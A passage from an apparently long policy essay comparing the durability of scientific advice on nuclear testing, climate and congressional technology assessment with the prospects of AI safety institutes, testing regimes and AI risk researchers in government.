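These numbers have limitations. The supplement to Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* lists errors in the original data, including 65 revocations attributed to the wrong president. Thrower's main results generally held after the corrections, but adding or removing control variables could turn some of the effects from positive to negative. The most stable finding was that disagreement between presidents matters. One order that Reagan signed in 1986 also accounts for about 23 per cent of the revocations in the original data. It cancelled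 more than 360 orders, all of which the White House described as obsolete or inactive.

Reagan's order shows a weakness in the third test as well. Those 360 measures had stayed formally in force for years after they stopped having any effect. Counting only revocations also misses partial changes. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the same subject, presidents later revoked 31 per cent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21 per cent and superseded 9 per cent. Half of the orders went through at least one of these changes, and some went through more than one. Very few amendments rewrote an order completely.

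Lowande and Poznansky found that orders lasted longer when their effects were hard to undo, for example because the government had sold land or declassified documents. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of these orders and 30 per cent of the rest. Orders that set up a presidential advisory commission generally belong to the second group, since the members can stop meeting at once and nobody has to take back any property. Such orders are also common. Pew Research Center reports that Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama used executive orders most often to change commissions, boards and committees.

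An average over thousands of orders can mislead badly about a particular one. Trump promised during his campaign to revoke Biden's AI order, and did so on his first day in office. A forecaster who relied on the average in 2024 would have put the risk of revocation well below one in five. The average is more useful for an obscure order that no candidate has mentioned.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied federal domestic programmes that Congress established between 1971 and 2003. Their data distinguish terminations from restructurings, mergers and funding cuts. They concluded that terminations and restructurings were common, and that a Congress was most likely to change, cut or end an inherited programme when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created the programme. A programme may therefore lose its funding while the act that created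 it remains in force, as happened with the OTA.

### Counts of advisory committees

None of these studies follows advisory committees specifically. The main source on them is the federal advisory committee database. The General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, maintains it, and agencies report each committee's charter, members, meetings and costs there every year. By Stuessy and Marchsteiner's count, agency heads could themselves close about 400 of the 1,021 committees that existed in 2023.

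A yearly total of committees cannot give a survival rate, because it stays the same if agencies close 50 committees and open 50 others. Calculating one would require following each committee from year to year and separating those that finished a temporary job from those an official wanted to get rid of.

In June 2019 Trump's Executive Order 13875 required agencies to close at least a third of the committees they had set up on their own authority by the end of September. Agencies could choose which committees to close to meet this quota, so a closure under the order is weak evidence that anybody objected to the committee's advice. A similar order applied to all of the roughly 400 discretionary committees in 2023 would have ended about 130, or 13 per cent of all committees, and none of those required by statute. Biden revoked Trump's order after 19 months, on 20 January 2021, when the presidency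 first changed party.

Closures since January 2025 have been more targeted. A February 2025 order named several committees for termination, including the one on long COVID, and the Commerce Department closed panels of outside experts who advised on the census and economic statistics. Trump renewed 22 other committees in a single order that year. A count of closures would also leave out EPA's science boards, which stayed open but lost all their members.

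### From an appointment to a lasting policy

All of these survival studies begin once an agency, an order or a programme exists. None of them measures how often a scientist's appointment leads to a policy that lasts. For that, the government must first adopt something the scientist recommended, and the measure must then survive:

chance of a lasting policy = chance of adoption × chance of survival

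If, for illustration, governments adopted one recommendation in five, and adopted measures lasted as often as executive orders go unrevoked (74 per cent), then about 15 per cent of recommendations (0.20 × 0.74) would be adopted and last. That figure would still overstate the advisers' influence, because it includes measures that the government would have adopted without them. The survival rates of agencies and orders are not enough to work out the true figure.

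A dataset that could answer the question would start with every scientific committee in the federal database, or a random sample of them, before anyone knew how each one ended. It would record each member's dates of service and reason for leaving. It would also list each recommendation, including those the government ignored, with the legal form of any measure that followed and whether that measure was in force, amended or unfunded in each later year. It would record changes of party and open breaks separately.

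Evidence of what the leader thought before receiving the advice would be the hardest to collect. Speeches, campaign promises, draft budgets and the replies that presidents must send to Congress about their committees' public reports would give some indication. Researchers would also need similar proposals that no expert committee had supported. If those became law as often as the supported ones and lasted as long, the scientists probably made little difference. Confidential advice would still be missing from the data.

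## Which explanations fit the cases, and how far they carry over to AI

There are five plausible explanations for why one adviser's work lasted and another's did not: a basis in statute, support from both parties, staying out of public controversy, usefulness to a leader who already wanted the policy, and turning advice into something that others can enforce. Counts of agencies and executive orders cannot explain the difference. With so few cases, any of the five explanations could fit some cases by chance, so the cases that fit badly are at least as informative as those that fit well.

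### A basis in statute

If statutes protect expert bodies, those that Congress created should outlast those that a president set up alone. The White House science office fits this prediction best. It has survived eight changes in the president's party since Congress founded it in 1976, whereas Nixon could abolish PSAC on his own. The OTA fits worst, because Congress closed it by cutting off its funding while leaving its founding act in place.

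These two cases are compatible if a statute mainly protects a body from people who cannot change the law or the budget. The American AI testing centre's troubles have come from the executive branch, so a statute should help it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress authorise the centre permanently and staff it with nonpartisan experts. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, also complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the centre has no statute and too little money.

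The institute also fears that a future administration will use such bodies for its own ends, as it says Biden's did by imposing diversity programmes on them. A law establishing such a body would do little to prevent this. The 1990 climate act, for example, required an assessment but let the administration choose who wrote it.

### Support from both parties

If this explanation is right, a government body should survive a change of power when the incoming party also wants it. The best example is Britain's AI Security Institute, though it comes from only one election. Labour had criticised the Conservatives for doing too little about AI, and it kept the institute's researchers when it took power.

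This explanation fits the endangerment finding on greenhouse gases least well. The finding survived Trump's first term because repealing it was legally risky, not because his administration wanted to keep it. The OTA, by contrast, was abolished. About 30 House Republicans voted to keep it, but their leaders wanted it gone. Support from party leaders therefore seems to matter more than the number of friendly members.

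The American AI centre has had Republican supporters from early on. Brookings notes that Representative Jay Obernolte tried to establish and fund it through a spending bill in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The White House still removed one of its directors after four days.

### Staying out of public controversy

The best evidence that quiet advisers last longer is that PSAC ended after current and former members dissented publicly. But James Hansen quarreled publicly with the White House twice and kept his career job at NASA, which is the best evidence against the idea.

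The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes advisers' public roles more precisely in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the available choices, often to one, while an "honest broker of policy alternatives" tries to widen them. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society of scholars who study science, gives Hansen as an example of an advocate because he said that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. It adds that honest brokers are more often organisations than people.

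The OTA was close to a pure honest broker. It consulted roughly 2,000 outside experts a year and usually gave Congress a range of options, according to the Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain*. Yet Congress closed it, while the advocate kept his post for 32 years. Pielke's distinction is useful for judging advice, but it did not predict who would last.

Pielke's categories can also be hard to apply. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his work in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that they blur in real cases such as the UN climate panel. PSAC is similarly hard to classify, because it argued for a test ban in April 1958 and nine months later released data that weakened its own argument.

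Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, helps explain why advisers cannot simply decide to stay out of politics. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff argues that the boundary between science and policy is not fixed beforehand, and that people draw it as they give and receive advice. In a separate essay, Jasanoff adds that scientists, officials and interest groups all use claims about the boundary to win the right to interpret the evidence.

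This happened repeatedly in the earlier cases. In 1958 Herbert York told his PSAC colleagues that a test ban was beyond scientists' competence. In 1989 the president's budget office treated Hansen's climate conclusions as government policy, which it had the right to edit. In 2026 EPA called the endangerment finding a legal question, so it did not have to win the scientific argument.

Jasanoff's work suggests a better version of the explanation, which is that advisers can safely speak in public as long as the leader accepts where they draw the line between science and policy. Nobody in the Kennedy White House objected when George Kistiakowsky testified for the test ban treaty, because he was supporting the president. The new names of the two AI institutes, which both dropped the word "safety", reflect the same dispute over boundaries. Matias, a technology researcher, warns in the essay *Strange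 Stability* (2026) that whoever defines such words can steer the policy.

### Usefulness to a leader who already wanted the policy

Eisenhower wanted a test ban before PSAC moved into the White House, and he used the committee's arguments to pursue one. This fits the prediction that leaders keep and listen to advisers who help them do what they already intend. The case of Nixon's last science adviser, Edward David, fits that prediction badly. David campaigned for the supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted, but Nixon abolished his office anyway.

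The political scientist John Kingdon explains the timing of policy changes. In his theory, they happen when three things that usually develop separately come together: a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and favourable politics. He calls this opportunity a policy window. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm that applies the theory to AI risk, explains that these windows are brief and unpredictable, and that the groups that influence the result have usually prepared their proposals and contacts beforehand.

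PSAC had a plan for a civilian space agency within five months of Sputnik, and Congress created NASA in 1958. The test ban proposal was ready by 1959, but the politics were favourable only after the Cuban missile crisis. PSAC's 1965 warning about carbon dioxide had neither favourable politics nor a ready proposal, since few politicians saw a problem and the report did not propose burning less fuel.

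Kingdon's theory is better at explaining why a measure begins than why it lasts. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how groups worried about advanced AI saw a policy window after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Two years later, Leicht thought the window had been too small for their ambitions. Biden issued his AI executive order during that period, and Trump revoked it within 15 months. A short window encourages advisers to use the fastest legal form, which is often the easiest to undo.

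### Advice that others can enforce

The last explanation predicts that a measure will survive if people outside the adviser's own government or department can insist on it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty fits this prediction best. It is still in force 63 years later, and each side could use its own instruments to check whether the other was complying.

Voluntary AI testing is the hardest case to explain. Nobody can enforce it, yet it has outlasted the compulsory test reports in Biden's order. Part of the reason is that the reports depended on the president's interest, and once that ended, companies had no outside party to answer to. Voluntary testing has continued because it requires little of companies and gives governments information they want, but either side could end it at any time.

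Private organisations can also enforce safety standards. The Hoover Institution (2026) cites Underwriters Laboratories, a private American body that began certifying products as safe in the 1890s. Building codes, insurers and retailers adopted its standards, so manufacturers effectively had to meet them. If insurers refused to cover AI companies that skipped independent tests, the tests might survive a president who disliked them. But insurers would need to see credible results, and the American centre has stopped publishing its findings on American models.

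Of the five explanations, enforceability best accounts for why measures last, even though the endangerment finding was undone after 16 years. Having a basis in statute better explains which bodies survive. Neither explains much about the security of individual experts, which depended mostly on whether they had career jobs, fixed terms or political appointments.

### Published comparisons with AI

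Most published comparisons are with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Its four themes are the first attempts to control the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international agreements and agencies, and domestic safety rules. How long scientific advisers last is not among them, so this literature only indirectly supports comparing AI researchers with PSAC.

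The closest studies concern the scientists of the 1940s. Hatz reports that Katja Grace examined Leo Szilard's efforts to keep fission research secret and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. They see this period as a rare moment when crisis made radical ideas respectable, though the plans failed.

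Other accounts are more hopeful about advisers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, Szilard and 68 colleagues petitioned President Truman in July 1945 not to use the bomb on Japan. The petition failed, but the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) writes that some of the scientists who tried to influence nuclear policy succeeded.

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general technology made of software, mostly in private hands, and much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because we can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. She also cites a more serious objection from Zaidi and Dafoe, that there is only one nuclear age to learn from. Adding cases from climate and congressional advice helps a little, but most of those come from the same country.

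Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* suggests that the OTA could have flagged the risks of generative AI before ChatGPT. Such arguments assume that members of Congress would use technical expertise if they had it, which an essay in Cato Unbound questions. The objection is a good one, since PSAC warned about carbon dioxide in 1965 to little effect. But Congress did act on the OTA's polygraph report, which answered a narrow question that members had asked.

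### Few patrons and suspected loyalties

Like the earlier advisers, AI risk researchers depend on a few powerful people. In February 2025, weeks after the change of president, neither the American institute nor the agency above it had a permanent head, according to Fortune (2025). International support has been just as changeable. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit with the 2025 summit in Paris that followed it, where Vice-President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

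The field's small size adds to the problem. The 2026 paper *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues found that close networks and shared jargon gave AI safety researchers influence but risked making them think alike. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in international organisations, where a tight network of advisers can speed up decisions but leave blind spots. A researcher from such a network may quickly get officials' attention, then lose it when one patron leaves.

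Suspicion of experts' loyalties is also old. Robert Oppenheimer was the government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons until he opposed building the hydrogen bomb, and his advisory career ended in 1954. At a hearing that year, he said politicians tended to see scientific advisers as academics "pleading a special interest" (Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today’s politicians about scientific advice*). He agreed that they were, but said the scientists had thought their interest was also the nation's. Unlike Oppenheimer, Collin Burns had not opposed anything when he lost the American AI post in 2026 over a former employer.

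Matias bases the suspicion instead on a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who found that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had contracts with weapons makers when they publicly criticised missile defence in 1968. The first draft of their article had supported missile defence, and the editors of *Scientific American* steered them towards opposing it. This damages their image as independent critics but not their argument about decoys, since the main contractor and Nixon's staff also found serious limits in the later system. Matias suspects that some warnings about future AI similarly serve the people who give them. Readers can test that suspicion only if researchers disclose their investments and consulting work.

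### Expertise inside the companies

PSAC's members came from universities and industry, and the government paid for most of the weapons they judged. With AI, the companies that the government may want to regulate have much of the expertise and nearly all the access to the most advanced models. The British and American institutes run tests, but with the companies' permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose.

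This makes lasting influence less likely. A company can withdraw access even if the government doesn't change, and it can usually outbid the government for staff. Outsiders also find it hard to follow what the companies have agreed to. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

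The best counter-argument is that companies also need credible testers. The Associated Press reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Experts can also keep their influence when they change jobs, as Paul Christiano may have done by joining an OpenAI committee that can stop a release. Cold War advisers were in a similar position, since PSAC's missile panel relied on briefings from an Army agency with its own project to sell. But the Army answered to the president, whereas a company may stop supporting testing when a bad result threatens an important product.

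### Disagreement about the risk

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. AI researchers agree far less about the chance of a catastrophe, and Hatz notes that governments lack the kind of shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. This should make AI advisers easier to replace. In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright found five critics of mainstream climate science to write his report. An official who wanted a reassuring report on AI would have far more qualified people to choose from.

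Several proposals are meant to build agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews calls for a scientific panel resembling the UN climate panel, and for continuing the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chairs. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the task to a leading AI research conference. A panel of governments would be more official, but its members could replace a chair they disliked, as the climate panel's members did with Robert Watson in 2002.

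The main reason to think disagreement matters less is that scientific agreement has done so little to protect policies. EPA repealed the endangerment finding after the National Academies had said the evidence for it was stronger than ever. The test ban treaty, meanwhile, passed while physicists were still arguing over underground explosions, because it left those explosions out. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) similarly proposes that people who disagree about the underlying theory of AI could still support particular policies, such as limits on military AI, for different reasons.

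This counter-argument is fairly convincing for modest measures. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks makes sense to people who fear human extinction and to people who fear only criminals. The counter-argument is less convincing for expensive measures, such as delaying a profitable model, because whether they are worth the cost depends on the size of the risk.

### Technology that changes within one appointment

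Between Christiano's appointment in April 2024 and his move to OpenAI's board in September 2026, AI models became capable of serious cyberattacks. An adviser's recommendation can therefore be out of date before an agency turns it into a rule. Hatz suggests that even the most relevant historical analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

Rapid change makes any one technical measure less likely to last, but it has less effect on a measure that does not depend on a technical estimate. Eisenhower's 1960 offer depended on a seismic threshold, whereas the 1963 treaty banned tests according to where they took place, so better seismology did not undermine it. For AI, a duty to let testers examine a model before release would probably last longer than a rule based on one test score.

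But rapid change also gives advisers more chances. Trump set up his own testing system less than 18 months after revoking Biden's order. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that a crisis could lead to global coordination. An adviser whose first proposal fails may get another chance sooner than the climate scientists did.

Many people now think such an opening has arrived. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised anyone who wanted an AI law to act between the November 2026 elections and the next presidential primaries. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. OpenAI describes "a closing window" for lasting safeguards.

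Some of these claims come from people who stand to gain if policymakers see the issue as urgent. *The current bottleneck is political will* says that Anthropic's Fable 5 model briefly caught policymakers' attention, but its author, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, openly warns readers to discount the argument. There have been several supposed windows since 2022, so missing one has not so far prevented another. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still gives the best reason to worry, which is that governments that wait too long could lose the practical ability to restrain advanced AI, even if they later want to.
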